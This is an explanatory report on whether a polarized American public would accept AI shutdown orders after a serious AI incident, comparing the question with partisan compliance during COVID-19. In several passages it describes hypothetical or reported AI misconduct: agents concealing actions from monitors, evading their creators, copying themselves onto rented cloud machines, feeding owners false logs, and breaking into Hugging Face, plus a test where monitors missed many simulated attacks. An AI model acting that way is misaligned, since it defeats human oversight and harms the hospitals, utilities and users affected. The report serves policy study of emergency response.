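# Would a polarized public accept emergency measures after a serious AI incident?

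## What would the public be asked to accept?

An emergency measure against artificial intelligence (AI) is a restriction that a government imposes quickly and outside its normal procedure because an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Governments already use such powers over other technologies. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model, and many passengers learned of it when their flights were canceled. In a prominent AI case in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, and everyone lost access to them, as Small Wars Journal recounted in *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

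After a worse incident, a government might need to keep an emergency measure in place for weeks or months. In a democracy, that requires the public and the legislature to tolerate it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where supporters of the two main parties deeply distrust each other. How much that distrust would matter depends first on what the government asks people to do.

### Incidents, orders and acceptance

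A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, deaths, large economic damage or a loss of human control. One example would be an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself instead of only answering questions) that handles a hospital chain's drug orders and alters doses over a weekend, killing a dozen patients. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at ten deaths or $100 million in damage, though it also covers some events that hurt nobody, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism.

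These quieter events pose the harder problem for public opinion. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own. They found no clear thresholds for when such a failure should trigger an emergency response. An agent that evaded its monitors and did nothing visible needs far more explanation than patient deaths do, and the public has to trust someone else's account of what happened.

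Much depends on who or what is found to have caused an incident, and how certain that finding is. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper about China's emergency system, distinguishes malicious people who use an AI to learn how to build weapons of mass destruction from an AI that evades its creators and gathers resources for itself. A government might shut down a model in either case, but voters would place the blame differently and probably want different remedies.

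Some people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to change minds or policy but not so damaging that it is too late to act. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that governments may, unfortunately, need an emergency before they worry enough to consider a halt.

The emergency measure that politicians discuss most is a shutdown order, a government instruction that a company stop running a model or cut off access to it. It is popularly called a "kill switch", which confuses the order with the machinery that carries it out. Refineries and chemical plants have standard shutdown machinery, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches*, but AI has nothing so simple. The strongest systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them, according to Axios'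 *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) also find it legally unclear who would give the order, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

"Acceptance" can mean support, compliance or acquiescence. When a town lowers a speed limit after a fatal crash, a resident who thinks the new limit is right supports it. A driver who thinks it absurd but slows down anyway complies. A shopkeeper who dislikes it but doesn't sue the council or campaign against the mayor acquiesces. People often do one of these without the others. Opinion polls mostly measure support, which is a poor guide to whether people will comply when no one is enforcing the rule, or how long they will acquiesce.

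### From one model to the whole network

Measures against AI vary widely in reach. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six escalating responses to an out-of-control system, from monitoring by the developer to cutting the electricity, which it calls the least precise and most costly step. The table also ranks measures, but by what people would notice. Its time scales are rough estimates.

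| Measure | Who must comply | What ordinary people lose | How fast it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle or shut down one model | The company running it, plus anyone else hosting a copy | A chatbot and the apps that depend on it, unless an older version or a rival can fill in | Minutes to hours if the model is doing harm |
| Cut off a class of users | The company, which must be able to tell users apart | Nothing for most people if the company can identify the class; the whole service if it cannot | Hours to days |
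| Halt new training | The few companies that train the largest models | Nothing at first; better models later | Days to weeks, unless the model in training is itself the danger |
| Shut down data centers | Data center operators; courts and utilities if an operator refuses | Every service on the same machines, including some that have nothing to do with AI | Minutes to hours |
| Restrict internet or cloud services | Many network, hosting and cloud companies, some of them abroad | Potentially email, payments, work tools and much else | Minutes to hours, before copies spread |

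Many people would notice if even one model were shut down. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and others depend on AI without knowing it because their bank or clinic uses software with a model inside. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world and that organizations need a plan for it. Throttling, which slows a model or limits its use, would disrupt them less, as would switching to an earlier version if they have kept one ready.

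The time available to act may be very short. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI rewrote its own procedure: when an automated monitor raises an alarm, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reported. No legislature works at that speed, and few agencies do. Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitor caught only eight of the 40 in every trial and never caught 20 of them. The longer a system runs unnoticed, the further down the table a government may have to go.

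Cutting off a class of users is gentler than a general shutdown only if the company can identify those users. In June, Anthropic had no way to check nationality at scale, so an order about foreigners became a shutdown for Americans too. People will judge a measure by how it affects their own access, even if its text applies only to others.

A halt to training is probably the easiest measure for the public to accept, since nobody loses a service they already have. But it does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett and colleagues make this point when they separate the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference (running a finished model). The model at fault in a serious AI incident will usually be a finished one, so a halt to training may not address the immediate danger.

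Below that row of the table, the number of people and firms involved grows quickly. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see, according to Colgan and colleagues. They describe a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds its owner false logs. The model's developer has no control over the hardware or the adapted agent. Neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly, and in two recent events backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

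Restricting the internet itself is even harder. In an assessment for the research organization RAND, Vermeer found formidable technical and logistical barriers, whether a government tampered with routing, disrupted the domain name system or physically disconnected equipment.

How well any of this would go depends on preparation that mostly has not happened. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask who would detect an unreleased model that had copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need. They rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities they list and judged that officials could improvise only one of the 13 in time. The ratings came from a small team that treats them as tentative. Still, a government with few precise tools is likely to use broader ones, which Feldgoise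 and colleagues expect to cause more collateral disruption.

### Ordering companies and ordering a population

COVID-19 is the obvious comparison for emergency powers and a divided public, but it is misleading in one respect. A lockdown depends on millions of people staying home day after day, keeping their distance in shops and wearing masks even when no official is looking. Police can fine a few people, but compliance is otherwise voluntary in practice. A partisan gap is the difference in percentage points between supporters of rival parties on an attitude or a behavior. Partisan gaps in behavior therefore weakened lockdowns directly.

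A shutdown order works more like the grounding of an airliner. The company revokes access, and everyone loses the service whether or not they approve. The House of Representatives bill, as introduced, reaches only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, which would probably be a small number. Mass compliance hardly matters for those orders, because users can switch to a competitor or try a foreign service but cannot keep the model running by ignoring the government.

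The companies might resist. Colgan and colleagues list commercial and legal concerns among the reasons a developer might refuse to act, and getting a court order to compel it would take time. A company would have more reason to fight if it believed the public was on its side.

A shutdown order requires most people to acquiesce. Users lose a service, and some lose income with it. They are also voters, and if the law contains a sunset clause, which ends an emergency power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, legislators will hear from them. People who are angry enough can also end a measure early through lawsuits, lobbying by their employers, or pressure on an official who would rather focus on other issues. Leaders often benefit from a rally effect at the start of a crisis, a short-lived rise in support for them and for institutions. The harder period comes later, when the danger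 seems to have passed and the service is still missing.

### Measures that reach households

The comparison with airliners does not hold when no company controls the system. Some developers release their models openly by publishing the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. A government can order the developer to take down the original but cannot recall the copies. Somani and colleagues add that people can use and modify such models unmonitored, which makes trouble harder to detect.

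A measure that applies in only one country has a similar problem. The British government rejected a kill switch in September 2026, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if the same systems stayed available elsewhere (Slashdot, relaying the BBC, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

If a rogue system spread to personal computers, the measures against it would start to look like a lockdown. Barnett and colleagues doubt that a shutdown would be feasible then. The ideas they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Their milder proposals include requiring people to prove their identity, or that they are human, to use online financial services and work platforms, and running publicity campaigns that ask people not to cooperate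 with rogue AI systems. They also mention limits on sales of powerful home computers and gaming chips. A government would again need millions of people to cooperate, and a partisan gap in behavior could weaken the measures as it did lockdowns.

### Why party could matter where the parties agree

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever they propose. It differs from disagreement over policy, as when one voter wants strict testing before a model's release and another thinks that testing will give China the lead. Two neighbors may hold identical views on testing and still each assume that the other's party has bad intentions. This distrust comes to shape views on particular policies largely through elite cues, which are signals from politicians, commentators or other prominent figures about what position to take. Such cues should matter most where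 people cannot judge the facts themselves, and hardly anyone can judge whether a model has escaped its controls.

Democrats and Republicans barely differ on the general idea of an AI off switch. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans agreed. The five-point partisan gap may be noise in a sample that size. But the question specified no mechanism, and polling ended on June 11, the day before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, so respondents were approving a general principle rather than a particular shutdown. A question that names the politician, agency or company involved comes closer to the choice people would face after a serious AI incident.

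A real order comes from a particular administration and applies to a particular company. A voter who favors off switches but despises the president can conclude that officials exaggerated the incident, or that they were punishing a company they disliked, and oppose the order without changing any view about AI policy. The president's followers can make the opposite mistake and accept an order that deserved more suspicion. These reactions are not inevitable. The House bill has one sponsor from each party, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), and if leaders on both sides defended an order in its first days, partisan dislike would affect public opinion much less.

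## Who followed emergency orders during COVID-19?

COVID-19 was a large test of whether Americans who distrust each other will follow the same emergency rules. At first, most people in both parties did, though party still predicted who did not. Over the next year, the partisan gap grew wide for some behaviors and stayed narrow for others. Researchers could track this closely because phones recorded people's movements and several polls repeated the same questions for months.

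### A large response in both parties

In mid-April 2020, Americans made about 63% fewer visits to shops, restaurants and other public places than in late January. *Polarization and Public Health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) bases this estimate on location data from about 45 million mobile devices. In an early version of the paper, the mid-April gap between very Republican and very Democratic counties equaled only about 8% of the total drop, so even very Republican counties had given up most of their usual outings.

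The same team surveyed 2,000 adults between April 4 and 7. Strong Democrats said they had cut their contact with other people by 72%, and strong Republicans by 68%, adjusted for factors such as age and income.

Mask wearing spread even faster. *The Emergent Partisan Gap in Social Distancing*, by Fleming-Wood, Margalit and Schaffner, used polls that asked about the same habits almost every week. In late March, fewer than one in four Americans reported wearing a mask in public. On April 3, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reversed its advice and recommended masks. By the end of the month, 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said they wore one.

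It is harder to tell how much of this was obedience. *The Party-Line Pandemic* (Camobreco and He, 2021) estimated that a state lockdown order by itself reduced how far people traveled by about 7.5% of the pre-pandemic level. This figure measures distance, so it can't be compared directly with the 63% drop in visits, but it suggests that the orders accounted for a modest part of the change. Many people stayed home because they were afraid of the virus or because their office had closed, and phone records don't distinguish them from people who were following orders.

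### How large was the partisan gap?

Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues tracked about 15 million phones in roughly 3,000 counties. People in counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less than people in counties that voted for Hillary Clinton, according to Scimex's *People in the pro-Trump parts of the US stayed at home less*, which carries the publisher's press release. That gap is in percentage points. Activity fell by 24% in Trump counties and 38% in Clinton counties, so the drop was more than a third smaller in Trump counties.

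*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) covered a full year and used a simpler measure, whether a phone left home on a given day. The studies' results are hard to compare at a glance because each team measured something different.

| Study | Phones and dates | What the team measured | Counties compared | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | About 45 million; January 27 to July 12, 2020 | Visits to public places and businesses | 10th and 90th percentiles of Republican vote share | 11.5% more visits in the Republican county in the week of April 6; 15.2% more in the week of May 11 |
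| Gollwitzer and colleagues | About 15 million; March 9 to May 29, 2020 | General movement and visits to nonessential services | Trump counties and Clinton counties | 24% reduction against 38% |
| Camobreco and He | Commercial phone data; during and after the 2020 lockdowns | Farthest distance traveled in a day | 25th and 75th percentiles of Trump's winning margin | About 8% of pre-pandemic mobility |
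| Fan and colleagues | More than 35 million; February 2, 2020 to February 7, 2021 | Share of phones that left home | 5th and 95th percentiles of Democratic vote share | About 4.5 percentage points |

How large these gaps seem depends on the overall change in behavior they are compared with. The share of phones leaving home fell only from 74.6% in early February to 67.8% in July and August, so a gap of 4.5 points was two-thirds as large as the whole national change. For Allcott and colleagues, the gap was a much smaller fraction of the change because visits to businesses fell so steeply in April. Visits could fall further because people can give up restaurants altogether, while almost everyone still leaves home for something.

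Camobreco and He describe their estimate loosely when they conclude that residents of a typical Republican county under lockdown moved about as much as residents of a typical Democratic county without one. Trump won both of their example counties, one by 15 points and the other by 55, because most American counties are Republican and many have few people. The comparison is therefore between a fairly Republican county and an overwhelmingly Republican one. If the same pattern held all the way to heavily Democratic counties, the full gap would be larger than 8%.

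Democrats and Republicans differed most in how often they made optional trips. Allcott and colleagues found the widest gaps in visits to hotels, restaurants, entertainment venues and shops, and no significant gap in visits to health care providers. In the data from Fan and colleagues, trips unrelated to work accounted for most of the partisan difference.

In surveys from the first 13 months of the pandemic, Republicans reported an average of 6.6 contacts a day and Democrats 5.3, according to *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics*. Among people who had contacts, 55% of Republicans wore masks, compared with 66% of Democrats. Despite these differences, the behavior of Republicans and Democrats overlapped a great deal.

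### When the parties separated

In several surveys, the partisan split appeared in late April or May. A Vanderbilt team led by political scientist Joshua Clinton interviewed more than a million adults during 2020. Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried in the first month and equally committed to social distancing, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers discover strong correlation between partisanship and social mobility* (2020). Republicans' worry began to fall in April, while Democrats' held steady. By September, Republicans were taking part in nearly twice as many social activities a day as Democrats.

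Fleming-Wood and colleagues also found that the gap opened in May. It appeared even in states that didn't start reopening until June, so Republicans weren't simply responding to looser rules.

Other studies found a difference earlier. Fan and colleagues found no partisan gap in phone data from February, a clear one in early March and a fairly steady one from then on. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, which draws on a survey from the start of the pandemic, reports that Democrats had already adopted more protective habits than Republicans. A modest gap probably existed almost from the beginning but was easy to miss while everyone was going out less. It became obvious once Republicans started going out again and Democrats did not.

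Whether the gap kept growing depends on the behavior. The best evidence comes from Canes-Wrone, Rothwell and Makridis (2026), in *When can individual partisanship be tempered?*, who used 164,327 survey responses from 54,216 adults between March 2020 and September 2021. Most of these people answered more than once, so the researchers could see individuals change instead of comparing one crowd with another. They looked at three behaviors:

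- **Isolating from people outside the household.** The partisan gap was 6 points in March 2020 and about 26 points a year later. By September 2021 it was back to roughly where it had started, mostly because Democrats stopped isolating as vaccines spread.
- **Wearing a mask.** The gap was 17 points when the survey first asked. It rose and fell during 2020, then reached at least 42 points in August 2021, when vaccines had made masks less necessary.
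- **Working remotely.** Democrats were only 2 points more likely to do so in May 2020, and the gap changed much less than the others.

Canes-Wrone and colleagues explain the pattern by how burdensome each behavior is and who can see it. Isolation is burdensome, so people stop isolating when the personal benefit shrinks. Wearing a mask is easy, and other people can see it and infer something about the wearer. Employers largely decide whether people work remotely, and an employee who refuses to come in may lose the job.

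The evidence on movement itself is less settled. Gollwitzer's team found that the partisan gap widened from March to May 2020, even where stay-at-home orders were in force. Fan and colleagues, who used a longer record, found that the overall gap held steady, while the gap in trips unrelated to work narrowed after that summer but did not disappear.

### Did orders or danger narrow the gap?

Some evidence suggests that binding rules narrow the partisan gap in behavior. Camobreco and He found a smaller gap while a county was under lockdown. Fan and colleagues also conclude that mandates help. They found little partisan difference in social distancing in early April 2020, when many states had stay-at-home orders, and a much reduced gap in mask wearing in February 2021, when most businesses and local governments required masks indoors.

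Strict orders plausibly narrowed the partisan gap in compliance, but the evidence is far from secure. The strictest orders were in force in the same weeks when both parties were most frightened and had not yet diverged, so a small gap in April could be due to timing as much as to the orders. And Barbalat and Franck (2022), in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility*, found the opposite relationship, with people in Republican areas moving around relatively more as restrictions tightened.

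Greater danger did not reliably bring Democrats and Republicans together. Among people over 65 or with a high-risk condition, Fan and colleagues found that Democrats were still about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to avoid seeing friends. Clinton's team found little sign that rising infections, hospital admissions or deaths made Republicans more cautious. Barbalat and Franck again disagree, finding that people in Republican areas moved around less as deaths rose. A worsening crisis may narrow a partisan gap, but these studies give no reason to count on it.

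### Was party the cause?

Geography is the most obvious alternative explanation. The virus hit dense, mostly Democratic cities first, so in April 2020 a nurse in Queens faced a much greater risk than a rancher in Wyoming, whatever their politics.

Allcott and colleagues dealt with this through a simple model. People keep going out until the benefit of one more outing equals its expected cost:

*benefit of one more outing = chance that it infects you × how bad infection would be for you*

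The model includes three reasons, other than different beliefs, why two people might behave differently. One of them may lose more by staying home, live where fewer people are infected, or be less likely to fall seriously ill. If none of these applies and their behavior still differs, they probably disagree about how dangerous the virus is.

The researchers then adjusted for rough measures of each nonpartisan explanation, including local cases and deaths, population density, age, income and the kinds of jobs in the county. Adjusting for state policies alone barely reduced the partisan gap. Adding the other factors reduced it more, but a substantial gap remained. The figures of 11.5% and 15.2% already include these adjustments. The researchers found no similar gap when they ran the same test on 2019 data, so the gap didn't just reflect longstanding rural habits.

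The researchers also tested whether respondents believed their own answers, since people sometimes give survey answers that flatter their party. They offered about half of the 2,000 respondents money for accurately predicting the number of new cases in April. The offer did not shrink the partisan gap in predictions. It did shrink the gap on an openly political question, which suggests that the money was enough to affect answers. Republicans and Democrats apparently believed different things about the virus.

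These findings don't prove that party itself caused the difference, because researchers can't assign people to parties at random. Johns Hopkins' *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, a review of Gollwitzer's study, points out that county data also can't show whether individual Republicans were the people who moved around more. Residents of Republican counties may also have to drive farther for groceries. And a vote for Trump may partly reflect something else, such as distrust of authority, that would have made people resist the rules under any president.

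The surveys avoid the county problem because they record each person's party and behavior. Allcott and colleagues found similar differences between Democrats and Republicans living in the same county, though with less precision. But surveys rely on people's own reports, and Democrats may exaggerate how careful they were while Republicans may understate it. Phone records don't have that flaw. Because the two methods have different weaknesses and their results mostly agree, the partisan gap is very probably real.

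Neighbors' behavior also affected whether people complied. *Local Norms, Political Partisanship, and Pandemic Response* (2023) combines a June 2020 survey of 2,404 adults with an experiment the following spring. The experimenters told some participants, truthfully, that most people in their state wore masks in public most or all of the time. Republicans and especially independents who heard this said they were more likely to wear one. The researchers conclude that local norms mattered at least as much as party. Local norms may also make partisan gaps between counties larger than those between individuals, since a Democrat surrounded by unmasked neighbors is likely to wear a mask less often too.

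The safest reading is that party predicted behavior beyond what population density, jobs and local infection can explain, but we don't know how much of the difference party itself caused. Politicians' messages are the leading possible explanation for how party may have influenced behavior.

### Trust across countries

If distrust between parties weakened the American response, countries where people trust their government and each other should have done better. The broadest test, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for things governments can't easily change, such as altitude, season and population density, then looked for links between the adjusted rates and 28 measures of health care, preparedness, government and society.

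Countries where people trusted the government more had fewer infections, and trust in other people was even more strongly linked to fewer infections. If these relationships are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced global infections by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40%. Official indices of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful relationship with infection rates.

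These numbers are often used to argue for trust, but they are weak evidence about compliance. The study tested each social factor separately. Low trust in other people was closely correlated with income inequality and corruption, so either could explain its apparent effect. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained, and that figure assumes that the two kinds of trust are independent, which seems doubtful.

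The infection figures are estimates based on deaths, hospital records and reported cases, and the quality of those records may depend on trust. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports more complete data in countries where people trust health workers, perhaps because people there are more willing to get tested, but no such link for trust in government. Undercounting in low-trust countries would make their infection rates look too low and hide some of the benefit of trust. Bollyky and colleagues tried to correct for undercounting, but an imperfect correction could bias the result in either direction.

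For emergency orders, the most relevant measure in the study by Bollyky and colleagues is each country's largest reduction in movement at any point in 2020 or 2021. Countries with less corruption reduced movement more, but the researchers report no such link for either kind of trust. In richer countries, where doses were widely available, trust was associated with higher vaccination rates. One possible reason for the difference is that fear or police can keep people at home for a week even in a country with little trust, while vaccination requires people to come forward. The measure also doesn't capture how long people kept their movement down, and trust might matter most for that.

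Within the United States, too, trust has been linked to fewer deaths, but without direct evidence that compliance explains the link. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower death rates where people had expressed more trust in others in surveys from 2002 to 2018. It offers noncompliance, together with income inequality, as a possible explanation. National averages also don't show how divided a country is. Average trust in the government could be moderate because everyone trusts it moderately, or because half the population trusts it completely and the other half not at all.

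### What carries over to an AI incident

Americans were already deeply polarized in March and April 2020, yet most of them accepted severe disruption for several weeks. That is encouraging for anyone planning an emergency measure. Measures after an AI incident might get less support at first, though. Anyone could catch the virus, so people who stayed home were protecting themselves. Few people would feel personally endangered by a model that had broken into a hospital network in another state, and losing access to a chatbot would not make them feel safer.

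For an order aimed at a company, remote work is a better comparison than movement or mask-wearing, because people had little say in it and the parties barely differed. The partisan gaps in movement and mask-wearing mostly don't apply to such an order.

People can behave similarly while holding very different opinions. In Gallup's March 2020 surveys, the gap in isolating was only 6 points, but people whose party did not hold the governor's office were already 20 to 25 points less likely than people in the governor's party to approve of their state's response. A government that looked only at compliance after a shutdown order would miss this kind of opposition until it reached the courts or the legislature.

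The direction of the partisan gap may not carry over to an AI incident either. Republicans were less cautious than Democrats during a pandemic that a Republican president often played down. The phone data give no reason to expect that Republicans would be the ones to resist an emergency order about AI, especially if their own president issued it.

When a measure does depend on households, as when a rogue model has spread to personal computers, the COVID-19 record may make success look more likely than it is. An epidemic slows when most people reduce their contacts, even if a minority refuses. A copied AI model might survive if only a few people were willing to run it. Compliance that would have been considered excellent in April 2020 could leave thousands of machines running the model, and a partisan gap of a few points could be enough to defeat the measure.

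## Why did compliance split by party?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the partisan gap in compliance. More than one can be true, but they make different predictions about the pandemic and have different implications for an order to shut down an AI model.

| Explanation | What it predicts about COVID-19 | What it would mean for a shutdown order |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal exposure to harm | People who faced the same danger behaved alike, whatever their party | Opinion would depend on who was hurt and who lost access |
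| Elite cues | Behavior changed when a person's own leaders changed their message | The split would depend on who defended the order and who attacked it |
| Dislike of the other party | The people who disliked the other side most were the furthest apart | An order from a disliked president would meet resistance whatever it said |
| Prior views of government and science | The gap was there from the start and was the same whoever gave the orders | People would divide over regulation and expertise, as they already do |

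### The same danger, different behavior

Unequal exposure to the virus is the weakest explanation for the split. Allcott and colleagues still found a substantial partisan gap after adjusting for local conditions. According to Brookings' *Politics is wrecking America's pandemic response*, party often predicted behavior better than infection rates, age or health did.

*Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a survey of 6,383 American adults in which party also predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did. *Morbid Polarization* (2022) reports that party differences in policy preferences grew over the first six months of the pandemic, with only limited evidence that exposure to the virus moderated them.

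Exposure probably explains some of the early difference between counties, but little of the rest. That is a reason to doubt that the damage from an AI incident would settle the political argument.

### When the other party narrowly won

To separate the effect of advice from the effect of who gives it, researchers need people who heard the same advice from leaders of different parties. American governors provided something close to that in March 2020. *Political polarization, social fragmentation, and cooperation during a pandemic* (Cornelson and Miloucheva, 2020) surveyed residents of 12 states where the Republican candidate for governor had won between 47.5% and 52.5% of the vote. All 12 governors were urging people to stay home.

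The study uses close governor's races because luck helps decide them. If a candidate wins by a few thousand votes, a rainstorm in one city could have changed the result. States where Republicans barely won should therefore resemble states where they barely lost, except in the governor's party. Lopsided states are less useful. A Democrat in Wyoming, for example, may enjoy disagreeing with the neighbors or be a newcomer with few local ties, and either trait could reduce cooperation under any governor.

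Democrats and Republicans in the same state live under the same rules, so the researchers looked at the difference between them within each state and asked whether it changed with the governor's party. These are the average numbers of precautions, such as washing hands more often or canceling a trip, that respondents reported:

| Respondents | Democratic governor | Republican governor |
|---|---|---|
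| Democrats | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Republicans | 2.9 | 3.1 |

After adjustment for age, education, race and sex, people living under the other party's governor took about 0.18 fewer precautions on average. The researchers also added 925 people from other states and used regression discontinuity to estimate how much behavior jumps at exactly 50% of the vote. The difference between the parties shifted by about 0.4 precautions at that point, with Democrats and Republicans contributing about equally.

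The survey can't show whether this split arose because the governor's opponents complied less than they otherwise would have or because supporters complied more. Every state had a governor from one party or the other, so there was no neutral group to compare with, and either explanation would fit the same numbers.

The effect is also less certain for staying home than for other precautions. People under an opposing governor were about 7 percentage points less likely to say they had canceled travel and about 4 points less likely to say they were staying home more, but the difference in staying home almost vanished in the analysis of the 50% threshold. When the survey asked where people had gone in the previous 48 hours, those under an opposing governor were not significantly more likely to report a nonessential trip. The respondents were paid online workers, younger and better educated than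 average. The sample also included elections won by as much as five points, and results like that depend much less on luck.

Cornelson and Miloucheva conclude that people complied less under a governor from the opposing party because they are less willing to cooperate when the request comes from the other side. These people were just as worried about the virus as those under a governor from their own party, and rated social distancing as equally important. They had seen no more skeptical information and thought their neighbors were complying about as well. They trusted the state government much less, but that accounted for less than a fifth of the effect on compliance. Cornelson and Miloucheva reached their conclusion by eliminating alternatives, which is weaker than testing it directly, but they considered a fairly long list.

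In the published version, *Political polarization and cooperation during a pandemic*, Cornelson and Miloucheva (2022) add that the effect was strongest where the state had acted most forcefully. That is a bad sign for shutdown orders, which are forceful by design. The overall damage was small, however, as they estimate that the effect increased COVID-19 cases by about 1%.

### Whose governor gave the order?

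*Who Do You Trust?* (Goldstein and Wiedemann, 2021) used phone records to compare movement before and after stay-at-home orders in about 3,100 counties. Republican-leaning counties reduced their movement less than Democratic-leaning ones, but the gap was about half as large when a Republican governor had given the order. The two kinds of county behaved fairly similarly in Ohio, which had a Republican governor, but in neighboring Pennsylvania, which had a Democratic one, Republican-leaning counties cut back considerably less.

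This result is suggestive at best. The narrowing was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of the researchers' six versions of the analysis, and it was weakest in the version that gave more weight to populous counties. The researchers also included states where the election had not been close, so states with Republican governors may have differed from the others in ways besides the governor's party.

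The partisan gap in compliance seems to have been narrower under Republican governors mostly because Democratic-leaning areas responded less to them, rather than because Republican-leaning areas responded more. In one of the two significant versions of the analysis, the published coefficients imply that an order reduced movement in a county that was 40% Republican by 0.58 on the study's logarithmic scale under a Democratic governor, but by only 0.39 under a Republican. In a county that was 70% Republican, the reductions were nearly the same, at 0.13 under a Democrat and 0.15 under a Republican.

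That would fit the idea that opponents reduce their compliance while supporters don't raise theirs. But timing could also explain it. Brookings notes that a state's politics affected when it issued its stay-at-home order. If Republican governors acted later, many Democrats would already have been at home, so the order would have changed their behavior less. The estimates are also imprecise. Still, a president who orders an AI shutdown shouldn't assume that extra enthusiasm from supporters will make up for lost cooperation from everyone else.

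### Three messages from a president

On April 17, 2020, President Trump posted messages calling on his followers to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, which all had Democratic governors and stay-at-home orders. A day earlier, his administration had issued guidelines that left the pace of reopening to governors.

In *Elite Cues and Noncompliance*, Dickson and Hobolt (2024) used this reversal to test whether an elite cue can change behavior. They compared Republican-majority counties in the three states with Republican-majority counties elsewhere that were also under stay-at-home orders. Movement in the two groups had followed similar trends before the messages. Afterward, movement in the targeted counties rose by about 2.2 points relative to its level before the lockdowns, and the share of people who stayed in one place all day fell by about one point. Democratic-majority counties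 showed no significant response.

Arrests of white Americans for assault, disorderly conduct and vandalism also rose in the three states, by about 0.3 per million people a day, but arrests of other Americans for the same offenses did not.

The effect on movement disappeared within a week. The true effect was probably larger than the estimate, because Republicans everywhere saw the messages and the comparison measures only the extra effect of having one's own state named. This is the best evidence that a politician's words can cause noncompliance rather than just match what followers already wanted to do. But three short messages can't explain a partisan gap that lasted more than a year; for that, cues would have to be frequent, as they were in 2020.

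Dickson and Hobolt also describe earlier studies of other messengers. In one, governors' tweets supporting social distancing changed behavior, especially in Democratic-leaning counties. In another, local differences in the audiences of two Fox News hosts, Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, predicted differences in health outcomes. Both hosts are conservative, so the divide between the parties can't by itself explain that result.

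### Dislike that came before the virus

Many surveys find that people who dislike the other party also hold strong views about COVID-19, but arguments about masks could have caused the dislike. James Druckman and several co-authors avoided this problem in *Affective polarization, local contexts and public opinion in America* because they had happened to measure partisan animosity in the summer of 2019, before the pandemic. They had asked people how warmly they felt toward ordinary supporters of the other party, whether they thought those supporters were honest or selfish, and how upset they would be if their child married one. In April 2020 they surveyed the same panel again, and 2,484 people answered questions about the pandemic.

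Partisan animosity in 2019 was strongly associated with people's attitudes toward the pandemic and the precautions they took. The association was weaker in places with severe outbreaks. This gives the exposure explanation a little support, since partisan feeling seems to matter less when the local threat is serious.

Cornelson and Miloucheva's study of close elections seems to partly conflict with these results. It found the effect of an opposing governor mainly in states with more hostility between the parties, as these results would suggest. Within those states, though, the effect came from people with milder feelings toward the other party, and the most hostile people showed almost none. The researchers suggest that people may react to how much they think the other side dislikes them. Strong partisans may also have been following national politicians already, so the governor's party made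 little difference to them. The subgroups were small enough that the pattern could be due to chance.

People who dislike the other party still need elite cues to learn which position on masks belongs to which party, so dislike and elite cues are more like parts of one process than rival explanations. How much each contributes is still uncertain. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2025 systematic review, found only nine eligible studies, four of them American, and all nine were cross-sectional.

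### Older views of science and government

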